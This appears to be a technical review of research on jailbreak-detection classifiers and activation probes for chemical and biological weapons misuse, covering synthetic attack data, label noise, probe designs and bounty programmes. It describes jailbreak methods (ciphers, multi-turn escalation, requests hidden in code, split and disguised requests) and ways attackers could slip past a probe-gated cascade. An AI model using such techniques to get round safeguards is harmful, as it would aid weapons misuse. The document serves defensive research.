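To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues applied chains of jailbreak methods to ten questions. The methods included jailbreaks from published research, ones from their own attempts to break prototypes, and text transformations. The team removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Some of the remaining prompts used transformations that were also in the training data, so they built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts from methods not used to augment that data. The set included some new jailbreaks and some designed to get past classifiers.

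Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attempts without the classifiers and 95% with them. Sharma and colleagues describe these attempts as held out, but Anthropic's announcement gives the same results for 10,000 generated prompts, of which 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers in place. If the 5,681 held-out attempts are part of that 10,000, their block rate could be slightly lower than 95%, but it would still be 92% even if they included all 440 successes.

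This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise disguises that weren't in their training data, although the test used only ten questions. The result may overstate how well they do. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to set the thresholds, so the test wasn't fully separate from development, though this probably made little difference because there were only two thresholds. More importantly, the attacks were fixed in advance, while a real attacker can change a prompt after each refusal.

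The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on those with familiar transformations. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. Although the held-out transformations were new to the input classifier, the output classifier may already have seen answers like the ones they produced. The held-out set also contained more jailbreaks that made the guarded model less capable, and the resulting poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

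Later measurements by Cunningham and colleagues support the second explanation's claim that disguises can damage answers, but not its claim that damaged answers are easier to flag. They tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level GPQA questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage.

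The first explanation is more useful for a probe. If an unfamiliar prompt can produce a familiar kind of answer, a probe that scores the answer's tokens may catch an attack it missed in the prompt.

### More data or more transformations

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on different amounts of the data and measured the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. In another experiment, they used a quarter of the full training tokens and varied the number of transformations. More transformations generally helped. If the amount of text stayed the same, as their description suggests, variety helped even without more data. Larger classifiers also caught more attacks, and for prompts, the gap between familiar and held-out transformations was smaller.

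These results are for fine-tuned classifiers, and probes may stop benefiting from more data sooner. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on about a quarter of their exchange data and found that adding more didn't improve it. A probe has far fewer weights to fit, so extra examples of the same kinds may barely change it. New transformations could still help, because they add activations from kinds of prompt the probe hasn't trained on.

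### Making variants of observed attacks

A fixed library contains only the disguises its developers thought of. In *Rapid Response*, published a few months before *Constitutional Classifiers*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how to update a defence after a new attack appears. They used six attack strategies, including ciphers, gradual escalation over several turns and requests hidden in code-completion tasks. They gave each defence one or a few successful examples per strategy.

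The language model Llama 3.1 70B summarised the method behind an example attack, then wrote attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. The team generated 1,000 attempts per strategy this way, added ordinary WildChat queries as harmless examples, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open text classifier with 8 billion parameters, on this data. They tested the classifier on new requests that used the same strategies and on altered versions of the strategies. For ciphers, the observed attacks used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and the altered ones used Morse code.

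With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged across three guarded models. Much of this reduction came from the variety of the training examples. With 1,000 generated variants per strategy, about 1.3% of attacks in the combined test succeeded, compared with 12% when the team repeated the observed examples to make a training set of the same size. The choice of generator mattered less, with the strongest model cutting attack success by about 40% relative to the weakest.

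The study's closest equivalent to a probe was a logistic regression on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent a prompt. Extra variants roughly halved the success rate of attacks against it, a much smaller gain than for the fine-tuned guard, and its performance dropped more than the guard's on altered attacks. A probe may have the same weakness, because it also depends on features it can't change. But the activations of a large guarded model, which Peng and colleagues didn't test, may represent a disguised request better than a text embedding does.

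The experiment also transformed only the harmful prompts. Its harmless training data and its test for false alarms both came from WildChat. A guard that had learned to flag all Morse code, for instance, could easily pass that test, because ordinary conversations rarely contain any. Peng and colleagues note that training on WildChat probably helped keep refusals on WildChat low.

Anthropic later included the method among its planned defences, writing that it could respond to newly discovered jailbreaks by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them.

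### Synthesising attacks in advance

Rapid response still requires someone to notice the first attack. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried to generate likely attacks before anyone used them. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 600 pairs of instructions. Each pair contained a plainly harmful instruction and a version with its purpose hidden in a scenario. The model could then disguise new instructions.

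Next, Liu and colleagues trained six copies of this model one after another. The loss pushed each copy to write prompts whose embeddings lay far from those of earlier copies' prompts. Other terms in the loss kept the prompts on topic and closer to harmful instructions than to safe ones. The embedding was the last token's activation at layer 10 of a Qwen2.5 model. A probe takes the same kind of vector as input, so this method could in principle fill coverage gaps directly in the space where a probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

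Liu and colleagues used the prompts to train models to refuse, not to train a classifier. They added either 3,000 prompts from their method or 3,000 simple rewrites to 3,000 examples from existing safety data, and compared the results. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when the existing data was Anthropic-HH, a public collection of human preferences between answers. GPTFUZZER mutates jailbreak templates, and ReNeLLM rewords a request and hides it in a task such as completing code.

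| Model and attack | Existing data only | With simple rewrites | With synthesised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTFUZZER | 100% | 94% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTFUZZER | 34% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM | 30% | 46% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTFUZZER | 32% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ReNeLLM | 56% | 96% | 72% |

The synthesised prompts worked very well against GPTFUZZER, whereas simple rewrites barely helped on the two larger models. Against ReNeLLM, the synthesised prompts left Qwen2.5 almost as vulnerable as before and made Llama 3.2 more vulnerable. Evidently, a diverse set of examples won't necessarily cover a particular future attack.

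It's also unclear how many of the synthesised prompts were working attacks. When used directly against the original models, they succeeded between 8% and 20% of the time, while ReNeLLM always succeeded. The models may have recognised and refused the prompts, or some prompts may have lost their harmful request. Giving the prompts to a helpful-only model and comparing its answers with those to the original instructions would help distinguish between these explanations. A developer training a probe on such prompts would need to do this first to avoid adding label noise.

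## Attacks written by models and the label noise they add

Sharma and colleagues ran such a check on model-written attacks after finding that training on unchecked ones made their classifiers worse. They used automated red teaming, in which a language model writes new attacks, to get examples that their transformations couldn't produce. Most transformations rewrite a single prompt, while many human attackers work up to a harmful request over a long conversation.

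### From an outline to a pool of attacks

A helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question taken from the synthetic data. It outlines a whole conversation in stages, each covering one turn or part of a turn. Further calls to the model then replace each stage with actual text. Sharma and colleagues use these two steps to make the attacks long and complex.

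The pipeline then tries the attack on a target system. Helpful-only models check whether the target's answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful under a specific definition. If the answer is harmful and not a refusal, the attack counts as a success and joins a pool. The pool can supply training data, and the pipeline can also show some of the pooled attacks to the attacking model as examples for the next round.

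In many of these successes, the response no longer answered the original question. For instance, an attack meant to get a production method for a nerve agent might end with a long account of why the agent is so dangerous. The checking model might classify that account as harmful, and the attack would be labeled 1, although an attacker would learn nothing useful from it.

Training on these attacks lowered the classifiers' scores on automated tests. Training on everything in the pool also made them refuse too many harmless prompts. Both effects could have the same cause. If a classifier learns to treat any long discussion of nerve agents as harmful, it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms, and so it misses more attacks.

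A small error rate in the success check can fill the pool with failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks really get an answer, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of the other 980. The pool then contains 20 real successes and 49 false ones, so 71% of its labels are wrong. If better safeguards cut the real successes to 5, the share rises to about 91%. Showing pool attacks to the attacking model could make this worse, because it would learn to imitate attacks that had drifted off the question. Sharma and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

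### Comparing each answer with a reference

To remove the false successes, Sharma and colleagues added an overlap filter. A helpful-only model writes a reference answer by answering the original question directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then decides whether the attack's answer contains enough of the same information, considering the main ideas, level of detail, accuracy, completeness and relevance. Only attacks that pass can go into the training data.

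In the nerve-agent example, the reference would describe a production method and the attack's answer would not, so the filter would reject the attack. Comparing two texts is also easier than judging whether a single text would help someone make a weapon, because that judgment takes knowledge of the field.

The filter can also reject successful attacks. Even a direct answer from a helpful-only model typically covers only about two thirds of the topics in a rubric compiled from five such answers, so a real jailbreak may produce an answer that differs from the single reference. A strict filter still makes sense, because rejecting a real jailbreak loses one example, while accepting a failed one adds a wrong label. Very long answers might get past the filter, though. In Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid people to attack a prototype, some attackers scored well because their answers were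 long enough to match the grading rubric.

Relabelling the rejected attacks as harmless and using them as hard negatives would add new errors unless someone checked each answer. An answer can miss the original question and still contain harmful information about something else.

### Harmless questions for balance

The attack pipeline produces only harmful examples. To balance them, Sharma and colleagues could add a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin is, how civilians can protect themselves, and whether international law bans chemical weapons. When they used this data, the attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

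These questions balance the subject but not the style, so a classifier can still use a jailbreak's style as a shortcut. To balance the style as well, a developer could have the same pipeline write roundabout conversations that lead to harmless questions. Sharma and colleagues don't describe doing this.

### Useful in one system and left out of the next

Sharma and colleagues found that data from automated red teaming improved the classifiers for the bounty programme. They used it both in the version that people attacked and in a later version with far fewer false alarms. But they left it out of the chemical-weapons classifiers, because preliminary experiments showed that its harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. They give no figures for how large the benefit or the harm was.

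The conflict could arise from the wording of the chemical-weapons constitution. Sarin is a Schedule 1 chemical, so a general question about how countries once produced it is harmful under a literal reading of the entry on production, but harmless under the category for vague information about chemical weapons. The model that wrote the balancing questions also started from a list that included harmful topics, which makes such questions more likely.

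Sharma and colleagues advise other developers to keep harmless questions away from the classification boundary. The advice seems to be about questions whose label is uncertain, rather than all questions that resemble harmful ones, since hard negatives are meant to do that. A question about whether a treaty bans sarin shares vocabulary with harmful questions but is clearly harmless. Reasonable people could label the question about past production either way, so a large set of such questions will contain contradictory labels.

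The developers left out the data only because of its harmless half. They could perhaps have kept the filtered attacks and checked the harmless questions against a more detailed definition, but they don't report trying this.

### What random errors do to the scores

Less than 2% of the training data can matter so much because the effect of wrong labels depends on where they are as well as how many there are.

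Let *p* be the probability that a text is truly harmful, given its activations. Let *r*₊ be the share of harmful texts with the label harmless, and *r*₋ the share of harmless texts with the label harmful. A text can get the label 1 in two ways: it is harmful and keeps its correct label, or it is harmless and gets the wrong one. The probability of seeing the label 1 is therefore

*q* = (1 − *r*₊)*p* + *r*₋(1 − *p*) = *r*₋ + (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋)*p*

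*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for flip rates that may differ from text to text. A classifier trained on the noisy labels estimates *q*, although its developers want *p*.

Suppose first that neither rate varies from text to text. The difference between two texts' values of *q* is then (1 − *r*₊ − *r*₋) times the difference between their values of *p*. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, the noise moves the scores closer together, but the more dangerous text still gets the higher score.

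For example, with *r*₊ = 0.2 and *r*₋ = 0.05, the scores run from 0.05 to 0.80. No text reaches a threshold of 0.95, but a threshold of about 0.76 flags the same texts that 0.95 would have flagged without the label noise. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper about a different classification problem, notes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty with this kind of noise. A developer can find the threshold without knowing either rate by measuring false alarms on correctly labeled harmless text.

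This result assumes plenty of data and a classifier flexible enough to represent *q*, which a linear probe may not be. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that random label errors can reduce linear classifiers trained with common loss functions to little better than guessing. That is a worst case, and label errors usually do much less harm on ordinary data.

An experiment on a different task gives some idea of how much wrong labels usually reduce accuracy. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions about messages, such as which department should handle a ticket. Replacing 10% of the 2,818 training labels with random wrong ones had no detectable effect on accuracy, replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 percentage points, and replacing 40% lowered it by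 8.7. The model's average confidence was also below its accuracy in every run with wrong labels added, as the formula would predict for compressed scores.

### Errors near the boundary

Attacks that drift off the question don't produce random errors. They put the label 1 on one kind of harmless text: long, roundabout conversations about dangerous subjects. Suppose that *r*₋ is 0.4 for such conversations and that all other labels are correct:

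| Text | True probability of harm, *p* | Learned probability, *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversation about a nerve agent's history | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Long conversation that may be leading up to a harmful request | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Short, ambiguous question | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 |

The second text now ranks above the third, although it is less likely to be harmful. For long conversations, *q* passes 0.5 when *p* is only 0.17, so the boundary has moved only for them. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold that suits long conversations is wrong for short questions.

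The balancing questions can also put the label 0 on harmful texts, which is the opposite error. If the two kinds of error were equally common for each text, and always below 50%, they would not move a boundary at 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove this for a sufficiently flexible classifier. They also tested a simple linear model on telling handwritten sixes from sevens, with more label errors on the digits that were easier to confuse. The model was 98.7% accurate with 16% of the labels wrong, and 94.5% accurate with 30% wrong.

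Misuse classifiers usually need a threshold above 0.5, where label errors do damage even if they are equally common in both directions. If harmful and harmless labels are each flipped at a rate of *f*, a threshold of *t* on the true probability corresponds to *t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*) on the learned one. For *t* = 0.95, that is 0.86 where 10% of labels are wrong and 0.68 where 30% are. If the developers use 0.86 for all texts, the classifier misses every harmful text in the group with 30% wrong labels, because no score there can exceed 0.7.

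Khan and Misri also compared random errors with errors between similar answers. When they changed 20% of the labels to the option their models most often confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random errors at the same rate. Each figure comes from a single training run. They also chose the confusable options using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference.

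Label errors can be concentrated in one part of a training set even when the overall error rate is very small. In a set of 70,000 examples, 2% is 1,400 examples, or about 700 attacks and 700 harmless questions. Suppose 210 of those 700 attacks no longer contain their question. Only 0.3% of the labels in the whole set would be wrong, and if the errors were spread evenly, a group of 250 similar texts would contain about one.

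Suppose instead that all 210 are long, general conversations about nerve agents, and that the rest of the training set has only 40 others like them, correctly labelled 0. A probe that can't tell the two sets apart will give all 250 a probability of about 210/250, or 0.84. It will flag harmless conversations of this kind even though 99.7% of its training labels were correct. A developer who checks a random sample of 500 labels would find one or two errors on average, and would probably not notice that the errors were concentrated in one kind of conversation.

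### Wrong labels in public datasets

Many probes train on publicly available safety datasets, in which people or language models have labelled each text. Measuring the error rate of these labels requires correct labels to compare them with, so researchers more often measure how much annotators disagree.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 examples from nine such datasets, including 6,939 from WildGuardMix and 4,425 from BeaverTails. Three language models from different companies labelled every example, and all three agreed on 20,133. The other 12,327, or 38%, went to human annotators. The models had to agree on whether an example was unsafe and, if it was, on which of 15 categories of harm it belonged to. More than a third of the unsafe examples belonged to several categories, which made agreement harder, so the 38% doesn't measure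 how many of the original labels were wrong.

People also disagree when the only question is whether a text is harmful. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people use a written policy to label answers to jailbreaks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.786, where 1 is perfect. If harmful and harmless answers were about equally common, two annotators would have disagreed on roughly one answer in ten.

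*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: annotators misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. One common misunderstanding is about what the label describes. Many datasets, including BeaverTails, give a single label to a prompt and its answer. If someone asks for help with a crime and the model refuses, the label "safe" is right for the answer but wrong for the prompt. Training a probe on prompts with such labels would teach it to classify the request as harmless.

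Ambiguous cases can also get their labels from a choice made during training. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset with 29,048 human-annotated examples, the majority label was "Needs Caution" for 3,840, or 13%. The developers counted all of these as safe because they wanted a permissive classifier. A stricter developer could count them as unsafe, which would change 13% of the labels without any re-annotation. These examples are borderline, and according to the theory, consistent errors in one direction on borderline examples move the boundary.

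Whether a label is wrong sometimes depends on the classifier's purpose. Suleymanov and colleagues built a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy, and used it to find answers that existing datasets had wrongly labelled safe. One answer recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. That breaks a policy against dangerous misinformation, but a chemical-weapons probe should label it 0. In another answer, a model agreed to write fake news but didn't write any. This breaks the policy, which forbids encouraging such a request, but labelling it 1 would train a probe meant to detect useful help to flag answers that contain none. Labelling an attack 1 when its question was never answered causes a similar problem.

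Having a second model check the labels removes some errors but not those that both models make. In Khan and Misri's data, a model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, and a second pass chose an answer without being told which one was intended. They kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. A model from another family still disagreed with 3.5% of the labels in their test data. In about half of the disagreements over which option to choose, it picked the option that their models most often confused with the original label. Some of these questions had only three options, so a fair number of these matches would occur by chance, but the result suggests that the remaining errors tend to be between similar answers.

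### Wrong labels in a test set

Collections of everyday text probably contain far fewer labeling errors than these, but even a few matter when the target is strict. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1% and tests a classifier on 1,000 texts labeled harmless, five of which are actually harmful. A perfect classifier would flag those five and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%. A classifier that flags six texts may have caught all five harmful ones and made one false alarm, a rate of about 0.1%, or it may have made six false alarms, a rate of about 0.6%.

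Using the same test set to choose the threshold would do more damage. To get down to one flag in 1,000, the developer would have to raise the threshold until at least four of the five harmful texts passed unflagged. If those texts are typical of real attacks, and all the harmless ones score lower, the lowest threshold that does this catches only about a third of attacks on average. This loss would be unnecessary, because the classifier made no errors at the original threshold and so already met the target.

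Reading the flagged texts solves most of this problem. A person who knows the definition of harm can check six flagged texts in a few minutes and correct the count. In a test set of attacks, the texts that the classifier did not flag need checking instead, since some may no longer contain a harmful request.

However, checking only the disagreements between the classifier and the labels favours the classifier. A harmful text labelled 0 that also gets a low score counts as correct, and nobody rereads it. This is especially likely if similar language models produced the labels and the classifier's training data, because they may make the same mistakes. To find these errors, someone also has to read a random sample of the texts where the classifier and label agree.

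## Anthropic's 2025 probes trained on 70,000 synthetic prompts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran an early test of whether constitution-generated data works for probes as well as for fine-tuned classifiers. They trained probes on the activations of a large model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family and compared them with fine-tuned classifiers of five sizes trained on the same data. All of them judged only the user's prompt. A prompt classifier takes the same input as the model it guards, so the two can share computation. Prompts also make up most of the tokens a service processes.

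### The training and test prompts

The training set had about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all of them from a constitution, and the researchers applied transformations such as translation and ciphers.

The test set was meant to be closer to real use. About 4,000 of its harmful prompts came from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, disguised with some transformations from the training data and some new ones. The researchers report one score for the whole test set, so the results don't show how much worse the probes did on unfamiliar disguises.

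Another 2,500 harmful prompts came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's prototype, which used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attackers knew nothing about the probes, so their prompts, like any fixed set of attacks, can make a probe look safer than it is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add that probes might be more vulnerable to direct attack than separate classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

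The old attacks may also have been unusually hard for the fine-tuned classifiers. The attackers were looking for prompts that a fine-tuned classifier would miss, and other fine-tuned classifiers may miss the same ones. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later found that two fine-tuned classifiers ranked attacks more similarly than a probe and a fine-tuned classifier did.

The researchers labeled these 2,500 prompts harmful because an output classifier had flagged the answers to them. This method excludes attacks whose answers the output classifier missed, which may be the most dangerous ones. It also includes prompts whose answers were flagged by mistake. If 250 of the 2,500 were harmless, a perfect prompt classifier would appear to catch only 6,250 of the 6,500 prompts labeled harmful, or 96%, and one that made the same mistakes as the output classifier would appear to do better.

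The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, so many of them sounded dangerous. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expected far more false alarms on this set than on ordinary traffic.

### Finding a short harmful passage in a long prompt

Each label applies to a whole prompt, and nobody marked which words were harmful. If someone hides one dangerous question in a long document, the label 1 is correct even though almost every token is harmless. The researchers tried three kinds of probe, which handle this problem differently.

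The mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens and computes one score from the average. Training is simple because each prompt becomes a single vector. But the probe is linear, so its score equals the average of the tokens' scores, and averaging can hide a short harmful passage.

The moving-average probe has the same trained weights and only combines the scores differently. It computes a probability of harm *s*ₜ for each token *t*, then updates a running average:

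*m*ₜ = *α s*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *m*ₜ₋₁, starting from *m*₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value *m* reaches. The researchers set *α* to 0.5, which had worked best in preliminary experiments, so each token counts half as much as the one after it.

For example, suppose that harmful-looking tokens have a raw score of 3 and all others −3, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Four texts of 1,000 tokens would then get these scores:

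| Text | Mean probe | Moving-average probe |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful-looking tokens | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| One stray token | 0.048 | 0.50 |
| Three stray tokens in a row | 0.048 | 0.84 |
| A harmful passage of ten tokens | 0.050 | 0.95 |

The mean probe barely separates the last text from the first, while the moving average separates them easily. But three stray tokens, perhaps from a single technical term, are enough to bring the moving average to 0.84.

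A probe that flags a text for a single run of stray tokens is more likely to raise a false flag on a longer text. If a long enough run starts at one token in 100,000, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance. Kramár and colleagues saw a trade-off between missed attacks and false flags on Gemini. A moving-average probe missed only 1.7% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the mean probe missed almost all of them. But the moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of the harmless very long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean probe. The researchers had chosen the thresholds without any very long prompts, so they could not correct for length.

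The moving-average probe is trained on averaged activations but scores single tokens, whose activations vary much more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had to penalise large weights heavily during training to keep the token scores stable. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training. They kept the moving average for live use because it stores only one number between tokens.

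The third kind, the suffix probe, reads only the activation of the last token instead of combining token scores. The developers first add a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains information that could enable biological harm. Because the guarded model processes this question after everything else, the last token's activation can draw on a relevant passage anywhere in the prompt. The question also includes a warning that harmful content may be hidden in fiction or code words, and an instruction to flag suspiciously unintelligible text without being overzealous. Part of the definition of harm therefore comes from the question rather than the labelled examples. The guarded model has to process the extra text, which takes more compute and may delay the answer.

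### Scoring only low false positive rates

Ordinary AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so 90% of it depends on rates above 10%, which no service would accept. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used log-space AUROC, the measure that He and colleagues also used for their probes. If TPR(*f*) is the share of harmful prompts caught at a false positive rate of *f*, and the scale runs from 0 to 1, the measure is

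*A* = (1 / ln 100) ∫ TPR(*f*) d*f* / *f*, from *f* = 0.001 to *f* = 0.1

Dividing by *f* puts the rates on a logarithmic scale, so rates from 0.1% to 1% get half the weight and rates from 1% to 10% get the other half.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier catches no attacks until its false positive rate reaches 1%, then catches all of them, while another catches 80% at every false positive rate. The first has a higher ordinary AUROC than the second (0.99 versus 0.80) but a lower log-space AUROC (0.50 versus 0.80).

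A developer could instead report the share of attacks caught at one strict rate, but the researchers found that too noisy.

Half of the log-space score still comes from false positive rates of 1% to 10%, which are too high for a final decision on ordinary traffic. These rates make more sense here because the harmless test set has many borderline prompts. A classifier that flags 2% of these prompts would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary conversations.

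### Results against fine-tuned classifiers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a method between a probe and a fully fine-tuned classifier, in which they retrained only the last layer of the large model and reused the computation from its earlier layers. The table gives each method's extra computation as a share of the computation needed to run the guarded model. Most of these figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

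| Method | Extra computation | Performance on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest fine-tuned classifier, which costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between fine-tuned classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between fine-tuned classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | About equal to a fine-tuned classifier that costs 25% |

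The moving-average probe beat a fine-tuned classifier that uses about twenty times as much compute. It has the same weights as the mean probe, so it outperformed that probe only because of how it combined the token scores. A developer who saw only the mean probe's results might have blamed the training data and collected more.

The researchers point out that the fine-tuned classifiers might have done better if they had started from small models trained on more text. Retraining more layers of the large model brought no clear gain. With 2, 4, 8 or 16 retrained layers, performance was slightly below that of the fully retrained model, and any differences were within the noise between runs.

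The researchers also used the probes as a first stage, sending only suspicious prompts to the best fine-tuned classifier. If *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the compute per harmless prompt is the first stage's compute plus *f* times the second's. With *f* at 5% and a second stage that uses as much compute as the guarded model, the total is about 5.1% of the guarded model's compute for the moving-average probe and 8% for the suffix probe. Using the moving-average probe or the classifier with one retrained layer as a first stage cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. But this test also used fixed attacks, and an attacker who learns to fool the probe can avoid the stronger classifier entirely.

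### Choosing a classifier by its validation loss

Choosing the classifier with the lowest loss on unseen synthetic prompts would have favoured the wrong classifiers in this study. Each fine-tuned classifier went through the training data once, so the last 100 batches, about 3,200 prompts, were still new when training reached them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the loss on these batches as a validation loss. The partially retrained classifiers did as well on the test set as some fully retrained ones but had much higher validation losses. Their losses were close to those of much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test set.

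A developer choosing by validation loss would reject the classifier with one retrained layer in favour of a fully retrained one that uses about six times as much compute and performs no better. The researchers attribute this to the partially retrained classifiers keeping most of a larger model, which helps them with unfamiliar prompts but not with prompts like those in training. Full retraining may also let a classifier learn quirks of the generator's writing, which would lower its loss on new synthetic prompts without helping it recognise attacks written by people.

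Part of the mismatch may come from comparing loss with log-space AUROC. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 ranks them perfectly but has a loss of 0.51. One that gives every prompt 0.99 or 0.01 and is wrong 2% of the time has a loss of 0.10, though it ranks some prompts incorrectly. Computing log-space AUROC on the synthetic validation prompts would show how much of the mismatch remains when the measure is the same.

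Validation loss can also mislead developers when they choose training data. If they add harmless prompts to stop the classifier from relying on a shortcut, such as the odd format in the earlier two-input example, its loss on the old validation prompts may rise even though it has improved on real prompts. Developers who kept only the changes that lowered this loss would then discard the added prompts.

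Kramár and colleagues found that validation loss was also a weak guide for choosing probes, even though their validation data wasn't purely synthetic. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. Its weighted test error was typically only 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the probe with the median validation loss. The probe that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. Changing the probe design, by contrast, lowered the error from 6.4% to 2.5%.

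A better validation set would include human-written attacks and real harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues recommend including real traffic when evaluating classifiers, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases. Developers would still need a separate set of attacks for the final measurement.

### The guarded model's existing idea of harm

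Sharma and colleagues got their best fine-tuned classifiers by starting from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They suspect that further training leaves a model with its own concept of harm. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained further to be helpful even when that meant being harmful also produced worse classifiers than the base version.

A probe has to read whichever model the company deploys, which is almost never a base model. It can still tell chemical weapons from explosives if the activations represent the two topics separately, because it can give weight to the first and ignore the second. But if the extra training has merged them into a general representation of danger, no choice of weights will separate them, however good the labels are.

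The evidence that base models are better is mixed, though. In the study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the best fine-tuned classifier started from the large model's assistant version, not its base version. That study covered biology instead of chemistry and used a different model, and either difference could explain the opposite result. Neither paper compared probes on the base and assistant versions of the same model, which would be the most direct test.

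A developer could run a base model alongside the deployed one to give the probe better activations, but that would remove the main reason for using a probe, which is that it adds little computation. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model monitored conversations from two smaller models. The larger model had to process every conversation again, so the probes lost that advantage.

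Developers also have to replace a probe when they replace the deployed model, because the probe depends on that model. They can reuse the 70,000 labelled prompts, but they have to run them through the new model and fit new probe weights.

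## Red-team transcripts and whole-exchange labels in Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 probes classified only the user's prompt. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations to classify the prompt and answer together. They tested it on red-team transcripts, which are recorded conversations where people tried to break the safeguards. Anthropic collects these by paying people to attack its models.

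### Paying people to attack the safeguards

Sharma and colleagues ran a bounty programme for their prototype through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The programme paid up to $15,000 per report and $95,000 in total.

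The researchers estimated that participants worked 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They counted the periods in which each participant was active in the usage logs, then calibrated the total against a survey of hours worked. They warn that the estimate may be too high because participants reported their own hours in the survey.

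Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a helpful-only model. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest. Like the transformed prompts, transcripts from such a programme contain a handful of requests disguised in many different ways.

The payment rules also affected the quality of the attacks. An answer earned full credit once it had half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, so participants earned no more by improving it further. In later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward to as much as $35,000 and added a bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail. They also replaced four of the eight questions then in use, gave participants the old questions and grading rubrics to practise on, and required them to document how they developed their attacks.

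Anthropic has continued these programmes for newer models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went through internal testing and an external bounty programme. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a domain.

### Turning an attempt into a label

A transcript shows what the attacker and the model wrote, but not whether the answer would help someone build a weapon. Experts can't read all of the hundreds of thousands of attempts, so Anthropic's researchers use rubric grading, which they also used to check transformed prompts.

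As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the rubric has 12 topics, such as feeding the starter, the ratio of water to flour and the oven temperature. If the direct answers cover 8 topics on average, an attack in the bounty programme succeeds when its answer covers at least 4. The automated tests of the chemical-weapons classifiers used a lower threshold, about a quarter of the average.

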